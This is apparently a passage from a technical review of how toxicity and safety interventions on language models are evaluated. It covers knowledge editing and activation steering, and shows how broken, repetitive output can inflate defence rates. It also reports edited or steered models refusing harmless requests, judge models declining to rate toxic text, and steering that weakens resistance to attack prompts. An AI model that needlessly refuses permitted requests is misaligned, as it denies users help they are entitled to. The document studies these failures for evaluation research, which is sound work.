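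Damage could also build up over several edits. The researchers edited the same model for ten unsafe behaviours, one after another. Repetition rose sharply in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Ministral-8B didn't become repetitive, but its unsafe replies increased, apparently because the edits interfered with one another. Only Llama2-7B improved steadily.

Results from Qwen2-7B are evidence that a large fall in unsafe replies can be real. In a separate test with 100 English items, two annotators counted 88 unsafe replies before the DINM edit and 3 after it. The automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, counted 84 and 7. But the researchers chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it had the least broken text, so the high agreement doesn't show how people would label a reply that repeats one word.

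### The repetition in DINM's own results

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem in their 2024 paper. They list as a limitation that DINM struggles with fluency, "often reverting to sentence repetition". Their main results show the change in both scores. The third column gives defence success on the attack used for the edit, and the fourth the average on the four kinds of changed input.

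| Model | Method | Defence success (%) | Changed inputs (%) | Fluency (n-gram entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 44.44 | 43.51 | 6.66 |
| | FT-L | 97.70 | 74.04 | 6.44 |
| | Ext-Sub | – | 58.92 | 4.14 |
| | MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 5.80 |
| | DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 5.28 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.33 | 47.30 | 5.34 |
| | FT-L | 69.85 | 57.38 | 5.20 |
| | Ext-Sub | – | 53.12 | 4.29 |
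| | MEND | 88.74 | 66.12 | 4.42 |
| | DINM | 95.41 | 96.84 | 4.58 |

FT-L fine-tunes part of one layer, MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, and Ext-Sub removes what a deliberately toxic copy of the model has learned.

All the methods lowered entropy, but a larger drop didn't always come with a larger gain in defence. Ext-Sub had the lowest fluency score on both models and the smallest improvement on changed inputs. On Llama-2, FT-L more than doubled defence success while entropy fell by only 0.22. A drop in entropy is therefore a reason to check the outputs, but it can't be used to calculate how many points broken text added to the defence rate.

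The paper also compares two versions of DINM on Llama-2, which differ in where filler tokens were added to make the training inputs equally long. With the filler on the right, DINM had an average defence rate of 86.74% on changed inputs and a fluency score of 5.28. With the filler on the left, the figures were 78.34% and 6.27. Some of the 8.4 extra points may come from broken replies, since the version with the higher defence rate also had much lower entropy, but shorter refusals would lower the entropy too.

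The paper gives five replies from the edited Mistral-7B as examples of successful defence, and at least four of them repeat themselves. In one, the model refuses to explain how to intimidate someone with foul language, then keeps repeating "It's illegal and unethical to assist with that."

Three of the four looping replies open with an apology and a refusal, so the model did refuse before the text broke. A reply that consists only of the word "Car" contains no refusal, but a program that detects repetition would put both kinds of reply in the same group. Not every broken output is a false success, so someone has to read a sample to find out whether a refusal came before the loop.

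### Perfect scores from collapsed text under steering

Two studies show the same effect under activation steering. Wang, Xu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on SafeEdit with strengths from −10 to 10. Without steering, the defence rate was 70.37%. Negative strengths push the model towards unsafe answers, and the rate fell as low as 16.60%. Below a strength of −8, however, it rose to 100%.

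Steering towards unsafe answers produced a perfect safety score. The researchers explain that such strong steering made the model repeat harmless tokens, and the fluency score fell from 5.39 to below 3. At a steering strength of −8, even the most likely next token had a probability below 0.08, so the probability was spread across many tokens.

When steering in the safe direction exceeded a strength of 5, the defence rate also reached 100% and fluency again dropped sharply. From the published rate alone, a reader could not tell whether a model at +10 had collapsed or had learned to refuse every attack. The result at negative strengths is more informative, because suppressed toxicity cannot explain it.

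With little extra work, any steering study could check whether broken text is raising its defence rate by reversing the sign of the steering vector and measuring the rate again. If a strong push towards toxicity also raises the rate, the classifier is counting broken text as successful defence at that strength. This doesn't prove that an equally strong push away from toxicity breaks as much text, since steering may damage fluency more in one direction than the other.

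Makarov found a less extreme case in October 2026 with a method that uses many directions instead of one. The method sorts the hidden states from comments into 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic clusters and pairs the toxic clusters with non-toxic ones. It then moves each hidden state mainly in the directions that belong to the nearest toxic clusters. A small value of the setting c pairs each toxic cluster with a few nearby non-toxic clusters, while a large value spreads the pairing over all of them.

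Makarov built on published code that uses c = 1. At that value, the text began to deteriorate at a strength of 2 and collapsed at 3. He measured repetition with distinct-4, which was about 0.9 at both strengths for the standard averaged-difference vector.

| Model | Distinct-4 at strength 2 (c = 1) | Distinct-4 at strength 3 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 0.82 | 0.63 |

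On Gemma, median perplexity under an outside model fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between the two strengths. Perplexity often falls when text loops, so a researcher who reported only toxicity and perplexity could have presented the collapse as an improvement in fluency.

The broken text also scored as less toxic. On Granite at a strength of 2, the version with c = 1 left 36% less toxicity than the version with c = 0.01, whose text was no more repetitive than the standard vector's. Makarov concludes that the lower score is not a real gain. But the two versions push hidden states in different directions, so the broken text may not explain the whole 36%.

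For one prompt in angry capitals, the standard vector led Gemma to write a repetitive but readable passage about a Black man in a news article, with a toxicity score of 0.061. With the c = 1 version, Gemma wrote fragments such as "of the. the. of the." that scored 0.002. Both scores are far below 0.5, so both outputs would count as successes in a defence rate. Using an average toxicity score instead wouldn't remove the bias, because it would rank the fragments as better.

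The same study also shows how to make breakage a less likely explanation. At a strength of 3, replacing the standard vector with the c = 0.01 version reduced the number of toxic continuations from 50 to 26 of 3,000 on Gemma, and from 128 to 30 on Granite. Distinct-4 stayed about the same, so extra loops cannot explain the improvement. However, distinct-4 doesn't detect fragments, and median perplexity on Granite was 17% higher with the c = 0.01 version.

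### Estimating breakage from published averages

Most papers don't publish the models' outputs, but readers can roughly estimate how many were broken from the average fluency score. The table gives the main results for EasyEdit2, including a second test of steering models towards positive sentiment.

| Model | Method | Defence rate (%) | Fluency | Positive outputs (%) | Fluency in the sentiment test |
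|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 58.29 | 4.619 | 59.38 | 4.901 |
| | CAA | 64.72 | 4.662 | 72.76 | 4.949 |
| | STA | 63.55 | 4.672 | 72.78 | 4.954 |
| | LM-Steer | 63.80 | 4.422 | 60.38 | 4.147 |
| | Prompt | 58.96 | 4.481 | 66.96 | 4.021 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 58.38 | 4.708 | 55.54 | 5.029 |
| | CAA | 66.88 | 4.371 | 66.32 | 5.050 |
| | LM-Steer | 73.47 | 4.425 | 59.38 | 3.320 |
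| | Prompt | 60.13 | 4.676 | 62.16 | 4.140 |

CAA is the standard averaged-difference vector. STA (Steering Target Atoms) uses a sparse autoencoder to refine that vector, keeping only the features that differ clearly between safe and unsafe examples. LM-Steer learns a transformation near the model's output, and the prompt method only adds an instruction.

CAA on Qwen is the case that most needs explaining, because entropy fell while the defence rate rose by 8.5 points. Suppose a share x of the outputs broke and the rest kept the unsteered average. If E is the average entropy of a broken output, then:

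4.371 = (1 − x) × 4.708 + x × E

If every broken output repeats a single word, E is 0 and x is about 7%. If the broken outputs repeat a phrase of five or six tokens, E is about 2.5 and x is about 15%.

Without steering, 41.62% of the outputs were toxic. If breakage was unrelated to toxicity, the same percentage of the broken outputs would have been toxic had they stayed intact. The formula for breakage then gives about 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second, or roughly a third and three quarters of the 8.5-point rise in the defence rate. Among the unbroken outputs, the defence rate would be about 64% in the first case and 61% in the second, compared with 58% without steering.

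These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- **Equal length.** If all the outputs were varied but about a fifth shorter, entropy would fall by the same amount without any breakage.
- **Unchanged entropy in the other outputs.** Steering might instead have made every output slightly more monotonous, in which case few or none broke.
- **Loops as the only damage.** Disconnected fragments need not lower the average.
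- **No link with toxicity.** If toxic outputs broke more often than others, breakage would explain more of the gain.
- **A non-toxic label for every broken output.** Any that the classifier labelled toxic would reduce the contribution.

Results from the prompt method suggest that such estimates can be too high. On Gemma, the added instruction lowered entropy by 0.138 but raised the defence rate by only 0.67 points. The same calculation attributes between 1.2 and 2.7 points to breakage, more than the whole gain. The instruction could have made the unbroken outputs more toxic, but it seems more likely to have lowered entropy without breaking the text, for instance by making the outputs shorter.

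A method can lower entropy and still bring a substantial improvement, as LM-Steer did on Qwen. It raised the defence rate by 15.1 points, of which broken text would explain about 2.5 or 5.3. At least under these assumptions, LM-Steer removed more toxicity than CAA and broke slightly less text.

The sentiment results suggest why toxicity tests are especially vulnerable to broken text. LM-Steer lowered Qwen's entropy by 1.7 in the sentiment test, far more than in the toxicity test, but the share of positive outputs rose by only 3.8 points. Broken text usually contains no insults, so it tends to raise the defence rate, but it has to express something positive to raise the positive rate. This is only weak evidence, because LM-Steer may also just have been poorly tuned for sentiment.

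On Gemma, average entropy rose slightly with both CAA and STA, so the averages show no sign of repetition. Wang, Xu and colleagues report similar results, including much larger gains.

| Model | Method | SafeEdit defence rate (%) | RealToxicityPrompts defence rate (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | None | 62.30 | 57.63 | 4.31 |
| | CAA | 85.78 | 73.98 | 4.38 |
| | STA | 89.93 | 76.98 | 4.29 |
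| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | None | 70.37 | 97.41 | 5.39 |
| | CAA | 91.48 | 98.75 | 5.42 |
| | STA | 95.78 | 99.33 | 5.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.78 | 58.38 | 4.04 |
| | CAA | 68.67 | 72.81 | 3.89 |
| | STA | 70.81 | 73.64 | 3.92 |

On the pretrained Gemma, STA raised the SafeEdit rate by 27.6 points and the RealToxicityPrompts rate by 19.4, while entropy fell by 0.02. If the single fluency score applies to both tests, the calculated contribution of breakage is less than half a point on either one. Breakage could explain more only if most of the broken outputs were fragments, or if the other outputs became more varied and hid the loss. Both are possible, but the results give no evidence of either.

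Llama-3.1-8B is an intermediate case. Its entropy fell by 0.12 with STA, which would correspond to 1 to 3 points of breakage. Its defence rate rose by 11.0 points on SafeEdit and 15.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, so most of the gain would remain after subtracting the breakage.

Steering can damage a model even when n-gram entropy stays stable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, STA lowered Llama's accuracy from 43.97% to 39.35% and the instruction-tuned Gemma's from 75.66% to 71.65%. These drops don't show that the replies to harmful questions were broken.

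### When breakage lowers the defence rate

Broken text can be toxic. A steered model that gets stuck on an insult may repeat it until the output ends, and a classifier will probably label the result toxic. Breakage then lowers the defence rate and makes steering look less effective than it was.

If 150 of the 240 newly broken outputs in the 1,000-prompt example repeated an insult, the classifier would label them toxic, and the steered defence rate would be 70% instead of 85%. The separate 150 toxic outputs that became fluent and non-toxic would still add 15 points, but breakage would subtract 3. In the formula, the bias reverses whenever w is larger than t, that is, when more of the affected outputs are labelled toxic after breaking than before.

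Breakage can easily lower the defence rate on a test where the unsteered model is rarely toxic. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on RealToxicityPrompts, t would be 2.59% if breakage were unrelated to toxicity. Breakage would then lower the defence rate if the classifier labelled as few as about one in 38 broken outputs toxic.

Loops in the unsteered outputs also complicate the comparison. Makarov used greedy decoding, which often makes a model repeat a phrase, and he notes that part of the measured fall in toxicity may come from steering the model out of loops on toxic phrases. Reducing toxicity by repairing text in this way would be welcome, but the reduction might be much smaller with random sampling, which produces fewer loops.

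Makarov also tested quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Without steering, a 4-bit version of Granite had a mean toxicity score 12% higher than the original's and was slightly more repetitive. He suggests that the repetition may explain part of the increase, though he didn't test this.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the classifier. A researcher can measure w directly by finding the broken outputs and checking how many the classifier labels toxic.

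## Judging toxicity and quality on the same output

Many papers report a defence rate and a fluency score separately. Even if both numbers are accurate, they don't show how many outputs were both non-toxic and fluent, because that also depends on how many outputs were both toxic and not fluent.

### What two averages leave open

Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are non-toxic and 80 are fluent, so 20 fail each test. If the same 20 outputs fail both tests, the other 80 pass both. If no output fails both, 40 outputs fail one test or the other and only 60 pass both. The share that passes both can therefore lie anywhere from 60% to 80%. In general, if D is the non-toxic share, F the fluent share and J the joint success rate:

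D + F − 1 ≤ J ≤ the smaller of D and F

If D and F add up to less than 1, the lower bound is 0.

J equals the product of the two shares, 64%, only if toxicity and fluency are unrelated. Broken text seldom contains insults. If the classifier labels none of the broken outputs toxic, the two kinds of failure don't overlap and J is exactly 60%. So when steering damages text, the lower bound is usually a better estimate of J than the upper bound.

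A method that scores higher on both tests can still have a lower joint success rate, J. A method with 80% on both might have a J of 60%, while one with 75% on both might have a J of 75%. The possible range is narrower when both scores are near 100%: if both are 95%, J is between 90% and 95%.

Average ratings are even less informative than shares because they don't show how many outputs failed. But in extreme cases, a problem can be detected from the averages alone.

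In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add steering vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with Detoxify and had GPT-4o-mini rate only fluency, from 0 for gibberish to 2 for fluent text. When they steered 18 heads of Mistral-7B, the average toxicity of its continuations of toxic sentences fell from 0.31 to 0.046, and average fluency fell from 1.83 to 0.30.

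The average toxicity was 0.046, so at most about 9% of the outputs scored 0.5 or more, and the defence rate at that threshold was at least 90%. The average fluency was 0.30, so at most 30% of the outputs scored above 0 for fluency. If both averages cover the same outputs, the joint success rate was at most 30%, or at most 15% if only a rating of 2 counts as fluent.

The main Mistral results use a milder setting with five heads, which left fluency at 1.70. But the paper also recommends 18 or 36 heads at the same strength for every model it tested, and the collapse on Mistral contradicts that advice.

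### Counting failures or successes

Dong and colleagues replaced defence success with a count of failures, which includes unsafe replies and repetitive ones. A safety judge finds the unsafe replies, and the repetition detector described earlier finds the repetitive ones. The detector works on tokens, or on characters if no suitable tokeniser is available.

The detector flags only severe loops, to avoid catching normal repetition, so milder loops and fragments don't count as failures. The paper doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't reproduce the counts from its description.

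A failure count also doesn't distinguish unsafe replies from repetitive ones. A model whose only failures are ten unsafe replies gets the same total as one whose only failures are ten repetitive replies, although the first model is dangerous and the second is useless. The definition also doesn't specify whether a reply that is both unsafe and repetitive counts once or twice. Publishing the two counts and their overlap would solve both problems.

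The joint success rate counts the outputs that pass both tests:

joint success rate = (number of outputs that are non-toxic and fluent) ÷ (number of outputs)

In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, the defence rate rose by 27 points while this rate rose by only 3. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on two thresholds. With a fluency scale from 0 to 2, a researcher has to decide whether a 1 is good enough, and reporting the rate both ways shows how much that decision affects the result.

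A joint rate also requires a toxicity label and a fluency rating for the same outputs. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, only 250 outputs per setting have a fluency rating, so the joint rate would have a standard error of up to 3.2 percentage points.

### A combined score for each output

Some evaluations combine several ratings into a single score instead of setting a pass mark for each. The best-known example is the steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It tests whether steering can make a model write about a chosen concept while it answers an ordinary instruction. A judge rates each output from 0 to 2 on three properties: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

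score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Each output's score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings, and is 0 if any rating is 0. Three 2s give 2, two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, and three 1s give 1. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) specify in *Steering LLMs?* that they calculate the harmonic mean for each output first, then take an ordinary average over the outputs.

The order matters. A researcher could adapt the score to toxicity by replacing the concept rating with a rating for non-toxicity. Consider two invented outputs:

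| Output | Non-toxicity | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent, relevant insult | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A harmless loop on the right topic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both outputs fail, and their average score is 0. If the researcher averaged each column first and then took the harmonic mean of those averages (1, 2 and 1), the result would be 1.2 out of 2, and the model would seem to produce passable text.

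An output with no rating of 0 scores between 1 and 2, and any other output scores 0, so the average score also gives a range for the share of outputs with no rating of 0. In AxBench, the standard averaged-difference vector had an average score of 0.239 across two Gemma-2 models, with two layers tested in each, so between 12% and 24% of its outputs had no rating of 0. Prompting averaged 0.894, which puts its share between 45% and 89%. These results are for adding concepts, so they don't show how well the vector removes toxicity.

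Readers can't tell from a combined score of 0 which rating caused it. An output that is mildly toxic, loosely relevant and somewhat awkward gets half marks, though few operators would want to show it to a user. The three separate ratings need to appear beside the combined score.

### The defence rate among fluent outputs

Discarding broken outputs before computing the defence rate makes the steered and unsteered rates cover different prompts, as in the 1,000-prompt example. That difference alone can make the steered rate higher than the unsteered one.

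Suppose an unsteered model produces 60 harmless and 40 toxic outputs, all fluent. Steering makes 20 of the toxic outputs non-fluent and changes nothing else. The defence rate, calculated over fluent outputs only, rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), even though steering produced no new acceptable outputs. If steering had made 20 of the harmless outputs non-fluent instead, the rate would have fallen to 50%.

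The figure is still useful if the paper also reports how many outputs remained, because:

joint success rate = fluent share × defence rate among fluent outputs

In the example, 80% × 75% = 60%, the same as without steering.

### Two studies that rate both properties

Saadatinia and colleagues had an OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, judge both toxicity and fluency in their tests of CircuitSteer, which steers at several layers at once. The CausalDetox study used separate tools for the two properties and added a small human evaluation.

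| | CircuitSteer | CausalDetox, automatic | CausalDetox, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | language model, from 0 (harmless) to 2 (extremely toxic) | Detoxify, from 0 to 1 | 0 (non-toxic) or 1 (toxic) |
| Fluency | language model, from 0 (not fluent) to 2 (almost perfect) | language model, 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

The CircuitSteer toxicity rubric covers insults, threats, dehumanising language, sexual violence and encouragement of self-harm, and its fluency rubric covers grammar, phrasing, transitions and repetition. The researchers compared their method with the standard vector, added at one layer or at several, over a range of strengths. The standard vector achieved its largest reductions in toxicity only where fluency dropped sharply, while CircuitSteer preserved more fluency.

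This is useful evidence that toxicity scores alone can make a method look better than it is. But the paper shows the result only as curves of average toxicity reduction against average fluency reduction. Although the judge rated both properties, readers can't tell from the curves how many outputs did well on both.

Neither scale penalises a change of subject, as one of the published examples shows. The prompt, given to Gemma-2-2B, was an angry complaint about being sent links to a website. CircuitSteer lowered the toxicity of the continuation from 2.0 to 0.0 and raised its fluency from 0.62 to 1.20, but the new text drifted to the subject of six homes being given to families.

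In another example, Llama-3.1-8B continued an insult to a named woman. Toxicity fell from 1.8 to 0.8 and fluency rose from 0.72 to 1.85, but the text still included instructions for her to report herself to HR and check her biases. Whether this output counts as a success depends on the toxicity threshold.

In the human evaluation of CausalDetox, two of the paper's authors rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. Their instructions said that fluency is independent of toxicity. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 without steering to 0.184 with CausalDetox, and the average fluency rating fell from 1.89 to 1.79.

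The difference in toxicity is three or four outputs out of 60, so it could easily be due to chance. The two raters agreed on toxicity 87% of the time. Since most outputs were non-toxic, the raters would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.6. The evaluation used a mild setting on LLaMA-3-8B, so it doesn't show how people would rate the collapsed text from Mistral.

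### Refusals and errors by the judge

A language model used as a judge may refuse to rate toxic text. Dong and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as safety judges, but both often declined to rate harmful text, so the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash instead. Newer judges may refuse less often than these older models, but researchers can check for refusals in any study by counting the missing ratings.

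Dropping outputs with missing ratings can bias the comparison because toxic outputs are the most likely to lack a rating. Suppose 40% of the unsteered outputs and 20% of the steered ones are toxic, and the judge gives no rating for half of the toxic outputs in each group. The defence rate among the rated outputs would be 75% without steering and 89% with it. The measured gain would be 14 points, although the true gain is 20.

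If software records a missing rating as 0, which means harmless on a toxicity scale, the most offensive outputs could count as successes. It is safer to have a person rate the unrated outputs, or to calculate the defence rate twice, once with all of them counted as toxic and once with none.

A judge can also agree closely with people and still be biased. In the human check by Dong and colleagues, the judge agreed with the annotators on 96% of the English replies, but it counted too few unsafe replies before editing and too many afterwards. It counted 77 fewer unsafe replies after editing, while the annotators counted 85 fewer. The Chinese replies showed the same pattern, with a fall of 81 by the judge's count and 87 by the annotators'. The judge understated the improvement here, but its errors could favour a method in another test.

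A rater who has just marked a text as abusive may also give it a lower fluency score. In the human study for *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raters first scored fluency from the response alone, then saw the instruction and rated how well the response followed it, and finally saw the target concept. They could not change earlier ratings. A toxicity study could use the same design, with fluency first, toxicity second and relevance last. If the rater is a language model, the study could use a separate request for each rating.

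The judge's instructions also need to cover length limits. Many tests stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, so an output may end mid-sentence. The fluency rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) includes a rule against lowering the score for this. Without such a rule, the judge may count an ordinary cut-off as damage, especially in tests that allow only 20 tokens.

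Fluency scores from different rubrics are not interchangeable. The rubric in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), for example, runs from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed. Researchers should publish their rubric and use the same one for steered and unsteered outputs. Human raters should check a random sample from both groups, including strongly steered text.

### Fluent, non-toxic and still a failure

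An output can be non-toxic and fluent but still useless because it doesn't continue the prompt. For example, if the prompt begins a sentence about a quarrel between neighbours, a civil paragraph about house prices would pass both tests.

To measure relevance, the judge must read the prompt as well as the output. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 means unrelated to the instruction, 1 means minimally or indirectly related, and 2 means clearly and directly related. The paper tests steering vectors built for particular concepts on prompts in English and four other languages. In the other languages, steering often still added the concept, but relevance and fluency tended to fall more than in English. A test of the intended effect alone would not have shown this.

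Relevance needs a separate rule for harmful questions, because the desired answer doesn't do what the user asked. If a user asks how to hack a cash machine, "I can't help with hacking a cash machine" is a relevant refusal. A soup recipe would be harmless but off-topic, and it wouldn't be evidence that the model detected a harmful request.

Needless refusals are the opposite problem. A vector made from refusals and compliant answers may push the model towards refusing everything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give an example from SafeEdit, in which an edited model refused to answer a factual question. Such a refusal is fluent and non-toxic, so it would raise both the defence rate and the joint success rate. It may also account for part of the fall in the edited models' question-answering scores, because a refusal is scored the same as a wrong answer.

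Harmful questions alone cannot reveal needless refusals, because refusing any of them is correct. The test also needs harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It needs an unsteered baseline too, because many models refuse some of these requests even without steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 16% of such requests in one test set and 57% in a harder one.

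Their paper studies specificity, which means that steering changes the intended behaviour and leaves everything else alone. It distinguishes three kinds:

- **General specificity** means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
- **Robust specificity** means that the related behaviour also stays the same under unusual conditions, such as attack prompts.

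The researchers steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests, and to protect it they included such refusals among the examples for the averaged-difference vector. The table shows their results for this vector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure | Unsteered (%) | Change with steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | 84 | +8 |
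| MMLU accuracy | 55 | −7 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 45 | +5 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 97 | −4 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests with an attack prompt | 55 | −28 |

The share of safe replies under attack fell by half, although the fluency score barely changed and neither benchmark change was statistically significant. All five steering methods weakened all four models' resistance to attacks, though by different amounts.

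This experiment shows that a vector can greatly change related behaviour while scores on the usual quality checks stay almost the same. It pushed models towards compliance, however, so it doesn't show that steering away from toxicity has the same effect. For toxicity steering, the corresponding check is whether the model still answers harmless requests, including those about sensitive subjects or in unusual wording.

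### Why benchmark scores don't settle the matter

Papers often report MMLU or GSM8K scores as evidence that steering has not damaged a model. These tests can detect a general loss of knowledge or reasoning, but they use different prompts from a toxicity test and score only whether the answer is correct.

The Mistral result from CausalDetox shows that fluency on toxic text can fall much further than a maths score. With the same number of heads and the same strength that reduced average fluency to 0.30, the model still solved 57.3% of GSM8K problems, about nine tenths of its 64.3% score without steering. At least 70% of its continuations of toxic sentences were incoherent. GSM8K answers are several sentences long, so short answers can't fully explain the difference. The worked examples in the maths prompts may have helped the model stay coherent, or the steering may do more damage on toxic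 text.

Saadatinia and colleagues found similarly small losses with strong CircuitSteer steering. On Gemma-2-2B, MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 43% and GSM8K accuracy from 23.6% to 22.0%. These results support their conclusion that the model kept its general abilities, but they don't measure whether its continuations of toxic prompts were relevant.

A benchmark can also be too hard to reveal damage. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K before steering, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. Its score could not fall, so the unchanged score doesn't show how steering affected the model.

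### A labelling scheme

A labelling scheme with five categories keeps these outcomes apart. The rater works down the table and uses the first label that fits.

| Label | Continuing a sentence | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | insults, threatens or demeans someone | does so, or gives harmful help |
| Broken | is a loop, fragments or empty | is a loop, fragments or empty |
| Needless refusal | declines to continue a harmless sentence | refuses a harmless request |
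| Off-topic | ignores the first half of the sentence | ignores the question |
| Acceptable | is a civil continuation that fits | answers a harmless question, or refuses a harmful one |

Some cases need explicit rules:

- A loop of insults is toxic, because it could still offend a reader. The rater should also record that it is broken, so that the study doesn't undercount damage.
- A refusal that turns into a loop is broken, with a note that the model refused first.
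- A sentence cut off by the token limit is not broken.
- Text that reports or criticises an insult is not toxic just because it contains the word.
- If the continuation task includes openings that nobody could reasonably continue in a civil way, the researchers should decide in advance whether a refusal is acceptable.
- An output that the judge declines to rate stays unlabelled until a person has read it.

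The following invented results for 100 prompts show what the labels add:

| Label | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 15 |
| Broken | 1 | 12 |
| Needless refusal | 0 | 3 |
| Off-topic | 4 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 55 | 60 |

The defence rate rises by 25 points, from 60% to 85%. The joint success rate, which excludes broken outputs, rises by 14 points, from 59% to 73%. The acceptable share, which also excludes needless refusals and off-topic text, rises by only 5 points. An operator who mainly wants to prevent abuse may still prefer the steered model, but the labels show the loss of quality that comes with steering.

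Labelling every output by hand is rarely practical. An automated judge can label all of them while two people label a shuffled random sample from each group, without knowing which outputs were steered. The study can then report how often the judge confused each pair of labels. Confusing toxic with broken text would change the defence rate, but confusing off-topic with acceptable text would not.

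## Comparing methods across steering strengths

Testing each method at only one strength cannot show which method is better. A method that steers more strongly usually removes more toxicity but damages more text, so it tends to score higher on defence rate and lower on fluency. Neither score shows how the method would have performed at a lower strength.

The same strength setting can change hidden states by very different amounts in different methods, so giving every method the same setting doesn't make them comparable. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of changing the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. One adds a vector, and the other rotates the hidden state without changing its length, so the strength of the rotation is a share of an angle. Their main score was attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply. They measured repetition by the average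 share of three-word sequences that are distinct, and gave a 0 to any output that failed a basic text check.

| Change to the hidden state | Strength | Attack success (%) | Distinct three-word sequences | Safe replies newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.5 | 41.0 | 0.54 | 10 of 200 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 86.5 | 0.93 | 3 of 200 |
| Addition | 4 | 45.5 | 0.57 | 4 of 200 |

Most of the apparent difference between rotation and addition was due to scale. At a strength of 0.5, rotation looks far more effective than addition but also far more damaging. At a strength of 4, addition nearly matches rotation on attack success and produces about equally repetitive text.

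Differences in vector length can mislead in the same way. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal steering vectors from different datasets. The lengths ranged from about 2.8 to 5.9 on one model, so the researchers rescaled all the vectors to length 1.

Even with rescaled vectors, one strength may not suit every method. *A Coin Flip Per Token* chose a strength for steering all tokens and used the same strength when steering fewer. This probably understates how well sparse steering can work, since it tended to work best at higher strengths.

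### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

The remedy is to test each method over a range of strengths and compare the resulting curves:

1. Run the unsteered model and every method on the same prompts with the same decoding settings. The strengths should range from almost no effect to obvious damage.
2. Score all the outputs for toxicity and fluency.
3. Plot one point per strength, with toxicity on one axis and fluency on the other, and join each method's points in order of strength.
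4. Compare the methods' fluency at the same toxicity, or their toxicity at the same limit on fluency loss.

Steering strength is no longer on either axis, so its scale doesn't matter. If one method's curve is better at every level of toxicity, that method is better on these two measures. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much toxicity or damage is acceptable.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues plotted such curves for strengths from 0 to 10. They cut off the graph where perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 3 points, to leave out strengths that produce nonsense.

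The tested strengths rarely give two methods exactly the same toxicity, so a comparison at matched toxicity needs interpolation, which estimates a value between two measured points. Suppose the baseline has a toxicity of 0.08 and a perplexity of 9 at one strength, and a toxicity of 0.04 and a perplexity of 11 at the next. A new method reaches a toxicity of 0.05 with a perplexity of 10. On a logarithmic scale, 0.05 lies this far along the way from 0.08 to 0.04:

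ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05) ÷ ln(0.08 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 0.68

The baseline's estimated perplexity at a toxicity of 0.05 is therefore 9 + 0.68 × 2, or about 10.4, and the new method's is about 3.4% lower. Interpolating on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one would put the baseline at 10.5 and the gain at 4.8%. Makarov also used a logarithmic scale and found that an ordinary one would have made his main method's gains 7 to 23% larger.

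Interpolation only works within the tested range. If the new method reaches a lower toxicity than the baseline ever does, there is no baseline result at that toxicity to compare it with. Extrapolating the baseline's curve is risky because fluency often falls faster as steering gets stronger. The baseline may therefore need to be tested at higher strengths than the new method.

The size of a gain also depends on where on the curve the methods are compared. If the baseline's text is becoming incoherent at the matched point, even a mediocre method will look much more fluent.

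### The selective map against the standard vector

Makarov gives a full example of a comparison at matched toxicity. His main method is clustered steering with c = 0.01, which kept its text intact where the text from the c = 1 version collapsed. He calls it the selective map because its push depends strongly on the token. The baseline is the standard averaged-difference vector, built from the same 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments.

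Both methods steered one layer halfway through each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 50 tokens, with greedy decoding. Makarov tested both methods at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and the standard vector also at 4, 5 and 6. He measured toxicity as the average score from toxic-bert, a classifier trained on Jigsaw data. He measured fluency as median perplexity under Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing the median because a few collapsed outputs had perplexities in the hundreds of thousands.

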